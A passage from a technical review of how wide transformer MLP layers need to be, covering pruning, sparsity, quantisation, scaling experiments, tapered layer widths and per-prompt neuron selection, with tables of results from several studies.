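The cut reduces arithmetic by a similar share, about 26% when generating a token, because each weight is used in one multiplication. When processing a prompt, the model multiplies by the token table only at the last position, so the saving rises to 33%. Attention also compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer, regardless of the hidden width.

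The model also stores the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In Llama-3.2-1B, this cache takes 16 × 1,024 numbers per token, or about 33 kB at 16 bits per number. The cache for a conversation of 20,000 tokens therefore uses as much memory as the pruning freed. At 100,000 tokens, pruning reduces the combined size of the weights and cache by only 11%, from 5.7 to 5.1 GB.

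### Why less arithmetic need not mean less time

A model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights from memory for each token. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* that this reading limits the speed at typical batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). Martra used Nvidia's L4 GPU, which reads up to 300 GB per second, so it needs at least 8.2 milliseconds to read the full Llama-3.2-1B and 6.1 to read the pruned one. Arithmetic matters more with larger batches, because one reading serves several tokens, and when a model reads a prompt, because it processes many tokens at once.

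Software takes a fixed amount of time to launch each operation, however small the matrix. GPUs usually work fastest when matrix widths are multiples of 8 or of a larger number, and 4916 is not divisible by 8. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) timed the routines that carry out matrix operations (kernels) on small devices. On a CPU, deleting whole neurons or attention heads reduced the time almost in proportion to the number of weights removed.

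Two pruned models of similar size can differ in speed. In *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization*, Ali, Niar and Talbi (2026) searched for ways to remove 37.5% of LLaMA-2-7B's parameters. Searching for a low parameter count produced a model that took 5.86 seconds on their timing test and had an average accuracy of 59.3%. Searching for low measured latency produced one that took 4.86 seconds and scored 56.5%. Which method was faster also depended on the chip. 2SSP, which narrows MLP layers and drops attention layers, was slower than a method that removes whole blocks on an A100 data-centre GPU (0.85 against 0.79 seconds for 100 tokens) but faster on a small Jetson Nano (40.5 against 49.9 seconds).

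### Energy and speed in Llama 3.2

Martra measured energy and speed on three benchmarks, with answers limited to 20, 50 and 150 tokens. On MMLU, which had the 50-token limit, a 40% cut lowered the 1B model's energy use per token by 17%, and a 60% cut lowered it by 23%. However, the time per answer rose by 13% and 18%. Martra concludes that pruned models suit batch processing better than interactive use. The averages over all three benchmarks suggest a different explanation:

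| Model and share of neurons removed | Tokens per second, one prompt | Time per answer, one prompt | Energy per token, one prompt | Tokens per second, eight prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 0% | 50.9 | 877 ms | 0.277 J | 264 |
| 1B, 40% | 50.8 | 1,321 ms | 0.237 J | 269 |
| 1B, 60% | 51.3 | 1,397 ms | 0.218 J | 273 |
| 3B, 0% | 29.5 | 1,268 ms | 0.597 J | 154 |
| 3B, 40% | 29.9 | 2,031 ms | 0.541 J | 161 |
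| 3B, 60% | 30.0 | 2,391 ms | 0.469 J | 163 |

The pruned models generated tokens as fast as the originals but took much longer to finish an answer, so their answers must have been longer. Multiplying time by speed gives about 45 tokens per answer for the full 1B model and 72 after the 60% cut. The three length limits average 73 tokens, so the heavily pruned model almost never stopped by itself. Siam and colleagues saw a similar failure in pruned maths models, which got stuck repeating themselves. The extra delay therefore seems to reflect a loss of quality rather than slower computation. Energy per token fell, but by the same calculation, energy per answer rose by about a quarter in the 1B model and by half in the 3B model.

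The pruned models were no faster per token, probably because of the fixed time needed to launch each operation. Narrowing a layer does not reduce the number of operations, whereas removing whole blocks does. The full 1B model took 19.6 milliseconds per token, more than twice the time needed to read its weights. The 3B model has 2.6 times as many weights but took only 1.73 times as long, which is close to the ratio of their block counts (28 to 16, or 1.75). The time therefore seems to have depended on the number of layers and hardly at all on their size. With eight prompts at a time, the 60% cut increased the speed by 3% in the 1B model and 6% in the 3B model.

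*LILA* (2026) found much larger gains from pruning MLP neurons alone. At 25% sparsity, with one prompt at a time on an A100, LLaMA-2-7B sped up 1.33×, from 25.6 to 34.0 tokens per second, and the 13B model sped up 1.64×. The missing weights do not easily explain these gains. If time were proportional to the number of weights, removing a quarter would give a speedup of at most 1.33×, well below the 13B result. The 7B model saved about 10 milliseconds per token, but an A100 can read all the model's 16-bit weights in about 9. Something else probably differed between the runs, so the result is weak evidence of what narrower layers save.

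### A pruned reranker

Rerankers sort search results by relevance. They read each query together with a candidate document and do not write an answer, so cutting arithmetic should help them more than it helps a chatbot. In *Yuanbao-Reranker v1.5*, Ma (2026) pruned MLP neurons and, in some models, groups of attention heads, retrained the models on ranking, and then removed their last layers. Together, these cuts removed 31–41% of the parameters and 39–49% of the arithmetic across ten models.

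If running time fell in proportion to the number of arithmetic operations, the speedup would be between 1.65× and 1.97×. For the larger of the two released models, with 2.37 billion parameters, Ma measured a median speedup of 1.49× on searches with 100 candidates, processed one at a time. This speedup comes from all three kinds of pruning together.

The ranking score, which rates the order of the top ten results on a scale up to 100, fell from 73.63 to 71.59. The unpruned 0.6-billion-parameter model in *Yuanbao-Reranker* (2026) scores 70.96, so the pruned model is only 0.63 points better than one with a quarter of its parameters. It has lost about three quarters of the lead that the larger model had before pruning. A smaller model from the same family was also a strong competitor to the Qwen3 models that Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues pruned, although here the pruned model stayed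 slightly ahead after retraining.

### Zeroing individual weights

Unstructured pruning can choose every weight separately, so it usually loses less quality than width pruning for the same number of weights removed. Randrianantenaina and colleagues developed a method called ETAPS, which removes weights in 32 steps. Between steps, it trains small adjustments to some of the surviving weights, using 67 million tokens of web text in all. The results for LLaMA-2-7B were:

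| Weights set to zero | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 7.26 | 60.2% |
| 50% | 6.66 | 8.20 | – |
| 70% | 10.99 | 10.87 | 49.2% |
| 80% | 14.17 | 13.09 | 44.5% |
| 90% | 20.98 | 17.39 | 38.8% |

At 50% sparsity, both perplexities are well below what GRASPrune reached by deleting whole neurons and attention heads from the same model, although GRASPrune did not adjust the remaining weights. At 90% sparsity, even the ETAPS model retains little ability. Models that cruder methods had ruined scored about 33%, and the ETAPS model kept only about a fifth of the original model's lead over them.

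The zeros save memory only if the software stores just the nonzero weights and their positions. If every 16-bit weight needs a 16-bit position, zeroing half the weights saves nothing, and zeroing 90% reduces memory fivefold. Randrianantenaina and colleagues did not time their own models, but cite a test in which a LLaMA-2-7B with 90% zeros came close to this, using 4.6 times less memory on an RTX 3090 GPU. With a kernel written for sparse matrices, its latency was only 2.5 times lower, although it needed a tenth of the multiplications.

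Without such a kernel, a sparse model can be slower than the original, because the chip has to look up where each remaining weight belongs and fetch the matching inputs from scattered places in memory. In the CPU timings of *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models*, unstructured sparsity was slower than the dense matrix. Block sparsity compromises by zeroing small rectangles of weights, which gives the chip regular pieces to work on. Xia, Lion and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, found that imposing such block patterns after training could sharply degrade a model, so they built the pattern into training. Width pruning avoids these problems.

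### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation keeps every neuron but rounds each weight to one of 256 values at 8 bits, or one of 16 at 4 bits. At 4 bits per weight, the full Llama-3.2-1B takes about 0.62 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors. Width pruning that leaves the weights at 16 bits cannot make the model this small, because the attention layers and the token table alone take 0.86 GB. Matching the 8-bit size would require deleting 77% of the MLP neurons, and Martra's 60% cut had already ruined the 1B model's predictions. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) lists several quantisation methods with modest reported accuracy losses at 8 or 4 bits.

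Few experiments compare pruning and quantisation at equal memory. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) did so for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in which Tigges and colleagues measured activation sparsity. The study used coding text to choose which experts to remove, then tested the pruned model on two sets of programming problems. Quantising the full model down to 3 bits caused essentially no loss in performance, so pruning had no advantage at those sizes. At 2 bits, the full model performed noticeably worse. A pruned model of the same size, stored at 4 to 5 bits, did significantly better than the 2-bit model on one test and tied with it on the other.

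This is only indirect evidence about hidden width. It probably makes pruning look more effective than it is, because removing experts that coding rarely uses is easier than narrowing a layer that every token passes through, and the tests covered only coding. However, removing experts did not speed up generation, because the model still used the same number of experts for each token, whereas narrowing the layers would reduce the number of weights the chip reads for each token.

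### Combining the methods

A pruned model can also be quantised. *NIRVANA* describes the two kinds of saving as orthogonal, and their effects on memory multiply. In Llama-3.2-1B, the 40% cut leaves 74% of the weights and 4-bit storage leaves 25% of the bits, so together they leave 18.5% of the original memory, or 0.46 GB. Pruning frees 644 MB in the 16-bit model but only 161 MB in the 4-bit one. The damage from pruning does not shrink in the same way, so pruning is less worthwhile in a model that is already quantised.

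Measured savings can fall short of this calculation. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) combined removing whole layers from LLaMA-2-7B with 4-bit quantisation. For a version with 6.7 billion parameters, memory use fell from 12.9 to 4.8 GB, whereas a quarter of the original would be 3.2 GB. With three layers removed, quantising first gave only 0–3% lower perplexity than pruning first on three test sets.

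The order of pruning and quantising may matter more for other methods. *Compression Technique Interactions* cites a 2025 experiment on a 3B model in which pruning neurons or other whole structures before quantising preserved quality. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) found that the better order depends on how strongly each method compresses the model. Some quantisation methods first rotate the weights, which spreads out unusually large values and makes rounding more accurate. The rotation can make later pruning more harmful, probably because it also evens out the differences used to identify dispensable weights. These experiments pruned whole layers or individual weights, so it is still unclear how much extra damage quantisation does to a model with narrowed MLP layers.

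## How wide MLP layers need to be when a model is trained from scratch

Brutzkus and Globerson's XOR networks needed extra neurons during training to find a solution that four neurons could express. Testing whether transformer MLP layers also need their width during training requires training models from scratch at several hidden widths. Apple's comparison of pruned and freshly trained models does not answer this question because all the models had the same narrow shape.

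When researchers narrow the MLP layers, they can either leave the model smaller or use the freed weights elsewhere. The smaller model almost always predicts worse. Moving the weights to attention, model width or depth keeps the total the same, but the experiment then shows only whether the weights are more useful there than in the MLP layers.

### Changing only the hidden width

Vaswani and colleagues ran a small test of MLP width in the paper that introduced the transformer. They trained English-to-German translation models, changing one dimension at a time from a base model with a model width of 512, a hidden width of 2048, and six blocks each in the encoder and decoder.

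| Change to the base model | Parameters | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden width 1024 | 53M | 5.12 | 25.4 |
| None | 65M | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| Hidden width 4096 | 90M | 4.75 | 26.2 |
| Eight blocks each | 80M | 4.88 | 25.5 |
| Model width 1024 | 168M | 4.66 | 26.0 |

When Vaswani and colleagues doubled the hidden width from 1024 to 2048, log-perplexity fell by 0.040 with 12 million extra weights. Doubling it again, to an expansion ratio of 8, lowered log-perplexity by a further 0.035 but added 25 million weights, so the improvement per added weight was less than half as large. It was still more than twice the improvement per weight from adding blocks or widening the residual stream. At this model size and on this task, an expansion ratio of 4 was therefore not too wide. However, they give only one score per setting, and differences of a few tenths of a BLEU point could be chance.

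### Many narrow layers in place of one wide one

Liao and colleagues kept the number of MLP weights the same but divided the neurons among several small MLPs that run one after another in each block. Each small MLP has a hidden width below the model width, so it narrows the vector before widening it again, and they call the design an hourglass. If u is the vector after attention, the block computes

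h₀ = u

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + MLPᵢ(hᵢ)

for each small MLP in turn. They compared four such designs with a standard gated model of 113 million parameters, not counting the token table. All five models had a model width of 768, 12 blocks and 85 million MLP weights:

| Small MLPs per block | Hidden width of each | Neurons per block | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 3072 | 3072 | 3.464 |
| 5 | 614 | 3070 | 3.458 |
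| 6 | 512 | 3072 | 3.464 |
| 8 | 384 | 3072 | 3.457 |
| 10 | 307 | 3070 | 3.465 |

The losses are practically the same. (The running text reports perplexity improving from 43.19 to 42.16, but the table gives 36.44 and 36.18.) Every model has about 3,072 neurons per block (the product of the first two columns), or four per residual stream dimension, so the models differ in shape but not in size. A transformer can evidently do without any single wide layer, but this experiment doesn't show that it can do with fewer neurons.

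The two arrangements should behave alike if each small MLP changes the vector only slightly, because the MLPs then all receive nearly the same input and their sum is nearly what one wide layer would compute. Unlike neurons in a single wide layer, neurons in a later MLP of the stack can respond to an earlier MLP's output, but this seems to help very little at this size. The stack also has to launch more operations, which slows generation on a GPU.

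Two further experiments did change the number of neurons. In one, Liao and colleagues varied how many small MLPs each block had. In the other, they always used four and varied their width. The model width was 1032 throughout, with 12 blocks and 51 million attention weights, so the results can go side by side:

| Neurons per block | MLP weights | Loss, varying the number of MLPs | Loss, varying their width |
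|---|---|---|---|
| about 415 | about 16M | 3.551 | 3.541 |
| 836 | 31M | 3.489 | 3.500 |
| 1,672 | 62M | 3.426 | 3.426 (same model) |
| 2,508 | 93M | 3.391 | 3.384 |
| 3,344 | 124M | 3.357 | 3.355 |

The loss depends on the number of neurons but hardly on how they are arranged, and it keeps falling as neurons are added. Going from 836 to 1,672 neurons lowered it by about 0.07, and going from 2,508 to 3,344 lowered it by about 0.03, with each step adding the same 31 million weights. More neurons helped throughout this range, so the argument for narrower layers has to be that the weights could be put to better use elsewhere.

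### Spending the weights elsewhere

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many shapes on web text and compared them at a fixed number of parameters, again without the token table. By their count, a block has about

2 × d_model × (2 × d_attn + d_ff)

weights, where d_attn is the total width of the attention heads and normally equals d_model. At an expansion ratio of 4, that is 12 d_model². At a ratio of 1 it is 6 d_model², so a model with the same number of blocks needs a model width 41% larger to reach the same total. Every change in hidden width was therefore also a change in model width.

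Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes, and concluded that the hidden width matters very little at a fixed model size. But two shapes whose losses differ by a few percent can differ a good deal in how well they use their weights. In the same paper, the loss falls in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only about 5%. By that formula, a model whose shape raises its loss by 3% needs nearly 50% more parameters to make up the difference.

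Later scaling studies do find a best balance between MLP and attention. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) fits the training loss against the ratio of MLP to attention parameters and gets a U-shaped curve, so the loss rises when the ratio is too high or too low. For mixture-of-experts models, *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best split of computation between experts and attention follows a power law in the training budget, with coefficients that depend on the model's sparsity. If the optimum moves with scale, a ratio that suits a small test model may be wrong for a large one.

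Liao and colleagues ran into the same problem when they let their hourglass models spend MLP weights on attention and a wider residual stream. Each row compares two models with the same total:

| Total parameters | MLP weights, standard → hourglass | Neurons per dimension of the residual stream | Loss, standard | Loss, hourglass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 85M → 62M | 4 → 1.6 | 3.464 | 3.426 |
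| 403M | 302M → 253M | 4 → 1.6 | 3.087 | 3.064 |
| 906M | 679M → 491M | 4 → 1.6 | 2.943 | 2.934 |
| 1,074M | 805M → 425M | 4 → 0.9 | 2.810 | 2.810 |

The last row is the most relevant to the width of an ordinary layer because its "hourglass" has only one MLP per block, a normal gated layer with 2,486 hidden neurons for a model width of 2,848. The standard model beside it has the same model width, hidden width and number of blocks as Llama-3.2-1B. Nearly half of the standard model's MLP weights could go to attention, a larger model width and four more blocks with no change in the loss.

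This is good evidence that a gated layer does not need a ratio of 4 at these sizes, but it has limits. The baseline's ratio of 4 is high for a gated layer, so a standard model with the usual 8/3 might have beaten it too. The advantage shrinks as the models grow, and Liao and colleagues suggest that larger models need some minimum of MLP capacity. Training used only about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 7,300 for Llama 3.2 1B. If neurons in wide layers mostly store rare facts, a short run may not fill them. The wider, deeper model at the bottom of the table also needs 74% more memory for stored keys and values, if both models use full multi-head attention.

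These results warrant some caution because the paper reports two different losses for the same 113M configuration, which has a model width of 1032 and four MLPs of width 418. The loss is 3.426 in three tables and 3.458 in a fourth, and this difference of 0.032 is almost as large as the gain over the baseline.

### One layer for many blocks

Another way to use fewer MLP weights is to share them between blocks. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) describes English-to-German translation models, trained on 296 million sentence pairs, in which several blocks share a single MLP or have none. The baseline has six encoder and six decoder blocks, a model width of 1024 and a hidden width of 4096.

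| Encoder MLPs | Decoder MLPs | Parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per block | One per block | 228M | 35.6 |
| One shared | One per block | 186M | 35.4 |
| One per block | One shared | 186M | 35.3 |
| None | One per block | 178M | 34.7 |
| One per block | None | 178M | 35.2 |
| None | None | 127M | 33.5 |
| One shared | None | 136M | 35.3 |
| One shared, hidden width 24,576 | None | 177M | 35.7 |
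| One shared, hidden width 49,152 | None | 228M | 36.5 |
| One shared, hidden width 98,304 | None | 328M | 36.4 |

In an encoder-decoder translation model, sharing one MLP across the encoder layers and removing the decoder's MLPs cut the parameter count by 40% and lowered BLEU by 0.3 points. Sharing attention weights did much more harm. So the redundancy in this model's MLPs was mostly between layers. Using the saved parameters to make the shared MLP 12 times as wide raised BLEU to 0.9 points above the baseline. Widening this single layer helped up to an expansion ratio of 48, but not at 96.

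The decoder results also contrast with Wang and Tu's finding that the decoder's feed-forward layers were the most important parts of their trained translation models. Here, training without those layers did less harm than training without the encoder's. The two experiments used different models and data, but the more likely reason for the difference is that a model trained without a layer learns to compensate with its other parts, whereas a model that loses a layer after training has no chance to. Deleting part of a trained model can therefore make that part seem more necessary for training than it was.

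The widest successful model has as many parameters as the baseline, but each of its six encoder blocks applies all 49,152 neurons, which takes 12 times the baseline's MLP arithmetic per block. Translation still ran faster than with the baseline because the encoder reads the whole sentence at once and the decoder, which writes one token at a time, has no MLP. A language model has no separate encoder, so the wide layer has to run for every token it writes. In a decoder-only version with 12 blocks, one shared layer of ordinary width lowered BLEU from 35.8 to 34.4. Widening that layer until the parameter count matched the baseline's raised BLEU to 36.1, but the model then ran about 13% slower. For English to Romanian, with only 610,000 sentence pairs, the wide shared layer didn't improve BLEU. All these results are for translation, which may need less stored knowledge than general text does.

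### Different widths at different depths

Almost every transformer gives all its layers the same MLP hidden width. Bayat, Behrouz and Courville (2026), in *Tapered Language Models*, tested this design on a 440-million-parameter language model. They divided the layers into three equal groups and moved MLP width between the groups without changing the total. Perplexity on held-out text was 16.28 with equal widths, 15.96 with the early layers widest, 16.61 with the middle layers widest and 17.29 with the late layers widest.

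They then replaced the abrupt steps with a gradual taper. In the cosine version, layer l of L (counting from zero) gets the hidden width

d_ff(l) = d_end + ½ (d_start − d_end) (1 + cos(π l / (L − 1)))

With d_start at 1.5 times the usual width and d_end at 0.5 times, a five-layer model would have widths of 1.5, 1.35, 1, 0.65 and 0.5, which average to 1. The linear taper falls by the same amount at every layer, and the sigmoid taper drops sharply in the middle. For the 440M model, with its uniform perplexity of 16.28, the results were:

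| Width of first → last layer | Cosine | Linear | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 → 0.75 | 15.18 | 15.96 | 16.44 |
| 1.375 → 0.625 | 14.59 | 15.80 | 16.44 |
| 1.5 → 0.5 | 14.44 | 15.96 | 16.12 |
| 1.625 → 0.375 | 14.59 | 15.64 | 15.96 |
| 1.75 → 0.25 | 15.49 | 16.28 | 17.12 |

The best cosine taper lowered the loss by 0.12, or 4.3%. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that is equivalent to almost 80% more parameters, a surprisingly large gain from rearranging widths. It is also odd that the cosine taper from 1.5 to 0.5 gains six times as much as the linear taper with the same endpoints, which changes layer widths by up to half the usual width and gains only 0.02. The two tapers never differ by more than about a tenth of the usual width. All the perplexities in the table are exponentials of losses rounded to two decimals (16.28 is e^2.79 and 15.96 is e^2.77), so the original gain from wider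 early layers is only two rounding steps. Differences between random starts could account for some of these results.

The gains were much smaller in larger models. Bayat and colleagues applied the best cosine taper unchanged to models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity on WikiText fell by 2.0% in the smaller model (from 21.86 to 21.42) and by 1.3% in the larger one (from 17.39 to 17.17), compared with 11% for the 440M model on the kind of text it was trained on. Still, average accuracy on common-sense tests rose by 0.1 to 1.0 points in all eight comparisons, which covered four architectures at both sizes.

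A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (2026), repeated the 440M comparison with five random seeds. It sets each layer's width by a geometric measure of how much the layer transforms the representation. The early layers are again wide, but the widths change less regularly with depth. These schedules lowered the mean loss substantially more than the cosine taper did. The paper presents this only as a comparison of means, and notes that it did not vary the width of one layer at a time to test whether the measure predicts how much each layer gains from more neurons.

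#### Why late layers might need less width

To explain the taper, Bayat and colleagues measured how much each MLP layer adds that the residual stream does not already contain. Let h be a token's vector on entering a block, and let m be what the block's MLP adds to it. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

ρ = (m · h) / (‖m‖ ‖h‖)

If h is (3, 4) and the MLP adds (0.6, 0.8), both vectors point the same way and ρ is 1. The sum is longer than h but has the same direction, so little changes, because the next layer first rescales its input to a standard size. If the MLP instead adds (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to h, ρ is 0 and the whole output is new. They averaged ρ over 2,048 tokens of WikiText-2 in GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the first and last layers. ρ was low in the early-middle layers and rose through the second half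 of every model, with a correlation between ρ and depth of 0.49 to 0.71. They conclude that late MLPs mostly reinforce the direction h already has and waste much of their width.

That inference is less well supported than the trend. An output with a ρ of 0.3 still has a component perpendicular to h that is about 95% as long as the output itself. A late layer may also do useful work by repeating a direction, if this strengthens the right answer relative to the alternatives. And ρ is measured on the sum of all the neurons' contributions, so it gives little information about how many neurons are needed to produce that sum.

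Pruning experiments give some independent support to making late layers narrower. Ling and colleagues damaged LLaMA-7B far less when they pruned late layers heavily and early layers lightly than when they did the opposite. If uniform models give their late layers too many neurons, pruning is partly removing neurons that a better design would not have put there. The dead neurons in OPT-66B are evidence against this, since they were all in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues' explanation is that early layers handle a limited number of shallow patterns, which would imply that widening early layers stops helping once a model is large enough. No tapered model so far has close to 66 billion parameters.

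#### Three studies, three best shapes

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, reached a different answer by removing the MLP entirely from some layers and widening it in the others to match the standard model's total. The widened layers made up 10% to 90% of the layers and sat at the beginning, middle or end of the model. Concentrating the neurons in 10–30% of the layers nearly always hurt performance, with WikiText perplexity up to 19% higher than in the standard model. Spreading them over 70–90% of the layers usually helped a little.

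The arrangement with MLPs in the middle 70% of layers did well at every size and came first in a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. There, its average improvement over the standard model across nine measures was 1.29%, against 0.69% with the MLPs in the first 70% of layers and 0.52% in the last 70%. That ranking depends on one measure, perplexity on LAMBADA, without which the averages are 0.64% for the middle 70% and 0.82% for the first 70%. In the 570-million-parameter model with 40 layers, putting the MLPs in the first 90% of layers was already slightly ahead (3.41% against 3.36%). Ikeda and colleagues also estimated the importance of each layer's MLP and found that the important layers were closer to the input in deeper models. Their evidence for the middle arrangement is therefore weaker than the overall averages suggest, and in deep models it does not clearly contradict the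 taper.

In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) varied the width of whole blocks. A narrow block has a smaller attention layer and a smaller MLP, and it reads and writes only part of the residual stream and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Among four shapes tested at 500 million parameters, the best was wide at both ends and narrow between them. For larger runs, they put the narrowest block three quarters of the way through the model, at 0.3 times the standard width. The loss fell from 3.452 to 3.430 at 200 million parameters and from 2.751 to 2.726 at 2 billion, with similar gains in between.

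This design also saves memory and arithmetic, because the number of weights in a block grows with the square of its width. Two blocks of widths 14 and 2 have as many weights as two blocks of width 10 (196 + 4 = 100 + 100), but their average width is 8 instead of 10. At 2 billion parameters, the average width fell by 11%, and the memory for stored keys and values fell with it.

| Study | What varies between layers | Model sizes | Best shape |
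|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues | Hidden width | 440M–1.3B | Wide early, narrow late |
| Ikeda and colleagues | Hidden width, with no MLP in some layers | 285M–1.2B | Wide in the middle 70%, none at the ends |
| Wu and colleagues | Width of the whole block | 200M–2B | Wide at both ends, narrow before the end |

All three studies found that equal widths were not the best choice, but they disagree on what should replace them. Part of the disagreement comes from their different interventions. Removing an MLP takes away a nonlinear step, as Bayat and colleagues object, so Ikeda and colleagues changed the model's depth as well as its width. Wu and colleagues also changed the residual stream, and their gain depended on how they widened the vector again. When they used a learned projection instead of letting the unused coordinates pass through, the 500M model did worse than the uniform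 one (a loss of 3.150 against 3.138). Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from the wider stream and not from where the neurons are.

Wu and colleagues also found that the variable-width 2B model used its hidden neurons much more evenly than the uniform one, measured by how often each neuron's activation exceeded 0.1 over about 253,000 tokens of WikiText-2. Rarely used neurons are therefore partly a result of the architecture, so the number of them in one model does not determine how wide a layer has to be in another.

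Uniform width is still a reasonable choice in practice. Apart from the 440M taper, varying the width lowers the loss by around 1% or less, and Wu and colleagues warn that software and hardware work best when all layers have the same shape.

### Whether a wider network is more prunable

Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, tested whether the number of weights that training needs stays the same as a network gets wider. They used small image classifiers, none of them transformers, and trained the same architecture at several widths. They then zeroed the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time and with no retraining, until accuracy on validation images had dropped by 5%. The share of weights left at that point is the network's effective density. If training needed only a fixed number of weights, effective density would fall as the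 network got wider.

The fully connected networks had two hidden layers, with 300 and 100 neurons at the default width, and learned to recognise handwritten digits. They are the only ones that cover a 50-fold range of widths:

| Width relative to default | Weights | Share that had to stay | Weights that had to stay | Share expected for a fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24,000 | 70.6% | 17,000 | 100% |
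| 0.5 | 126,000 | 50.7% | 64,000 | 91.0% |
| 1 | 266,000 | 43.3% | 115,000 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 592,000 | 39.0% | 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 622,000 | 6.0% |

The results contradict the fixed-core idea, because the number of weights needed grew with the network's width. The widest network had 81 times as many weights as the narrowest and needed 37 times as many. Even after pruning, it was larger than the unpruned network at twice the default width, which could already do the task. Training apparently spreads a solution over whatever weights are available.

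In Schoots and colleagues' experiments, the prunable share of weights stayed at 45–47% in residual networks at every width from 0.1 to 2 times the default, but rose from 29% to 68% in fully connected networks as they got wider. Their description of this share as largely the same at every size is therefore too strong for the fully connected networks. The wide networks had more prunable weights, but far fewer than if training had left all the added weights unused. Activation counts in T5 and recent open models show the same pattern, with wider layers using more neurons but a smaller share of the total.

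If a trained layer with an expansion ratio of 4 can lose 40% of its neurons with little loss in performance, that alone does not show that training at a ratio of 2.4 would have been enough. Layers trained at ratios of 2.4 and 1.4 might also be able to lose 40%. In that case, the 40% would be a property of trained networks in general and would give no reason to prefer one starting width over another. Checking this requires measuring the prunable share in models trained at several widths, which single-model pruning studies do not do.

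It is still unclear why training behaves this way. In the convolutional networks trained with the Adam optimiser, weights that started small tended to stay small, which would keep the prunable share steady at any width, but the opposite happened in the wider fully connected networks. Schoots and colleagues also looked for differences in what wide and narrow networks compute, with mixed results. They acknowledge that zeroing weights by size is a crude way to find the smallest working network. Deleting whole neurons could give different prunable shares. They point to earlier results on OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters that fit the pattern, but those models differ in more than their hidden widths.

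For transformers, the closest experiment measures rank instead of pruning. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) covers LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters at the standard hidden width. They were trained from scratch on web text with expansion ratios from 1 to 8 and a fixed model width. The paper tracks two kinds of effective rank in the MLP's hidden space. Soft rank partly counts weak directions, while hard rank counts mainly strong ones. Soft rank grew almost in proportion to the hidden width, with exponents of 0.87 to 1.07, so raising the ratio from 1 to 8 multiplied it by about 6 to 9. Hard rank grew more slowly, with exponents of 0.41 to 0.60, so the same change multiplied it by 2.3 to 3.5.

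Wider layers thus use their extra dimensions, but the share they use only weakly grows with width. The hard-rank figures are uncertain, since a power law explained only about a quarter of the variation in two of the three model sizes. Weak directions can also matter, as Staats and colleagues found in Pythia's MLP matrices.

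## Using only part of a wide layer for each input

A layer can be wider than any single input requires and still need its full width across all inputs. Suppose a layer has 8,000 hidden neurons, every text needs the same 2,000 of them, and each of 100 subjects needs 60 more that no other subject uses. A text on one subject then uses 2,060 neurons, about a quarter of the layer, yet deleting any neuron harms at least one subject. Pruning the layer to 2,060 neurons could preserve one subject but would damage the other 99. Software given the subject of each text could skip about three quarters of the layer's arithmetic without loss, but the device would still have to store all 8,000 neurons.

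Methods that use only some of a layer's neurons differ in how often they choose them. Choosing for each token follows the text more closely than choosing once per prompt, but the chip has to fetch different weights for every token, and fetching weights is often the slowest part of generating text.

### Choosing neurons for each prompt

Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, describe a method from Apple that picks a set of MLP neurons for each request and keeps it for the whole answer. A separate language model with 302 million parameters reads the prompt, and a small network turns its last vector into one score for every hidden neuron in every layer. An operator called SoftTopK rescales each layer's scores to numbers λᵢ between 0 and 1 that add up to t, the number of neurons to keep. It then sets all but the t largest to zero:

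mᵢ = λᵢ if λᵢ is among the t largest, and 0 otherwise

With four neurons and t = 2, the λ values might be 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives the mask (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0). The layer multiplies each neuron's output by its mask value, as with learned static masks, except that the mask depends on the prompt. The nonzero values change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can train the predictor and the main model together. Hou and colleagues first trained both on ordinary text, using each chunk of a document to choose the neurons for the next. They then trained both on several million instructions with answers.

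Their dense 3B, 6B and 9B models differ only in hidden width, at 6,656, 16,384 and 24,576 neurons per layer. The masked 9B model uses 6,656 neurons per layer for any one prompt, or 27% of its width. They compared it with the dense models and with a 3B model that they had pruned once and then distilled from a 12B teacher:

| Benchmark | Dense 3B | Static pruning, 3B | 9B with 3B active | Dense 9B |
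|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (average of three) | 34.3 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.8 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K | 69.3 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| MMLU | 61.8 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Common sense and science (average of seven) | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| IFEval | 77.8 | 80.8 | 78.9 | 81.7 |

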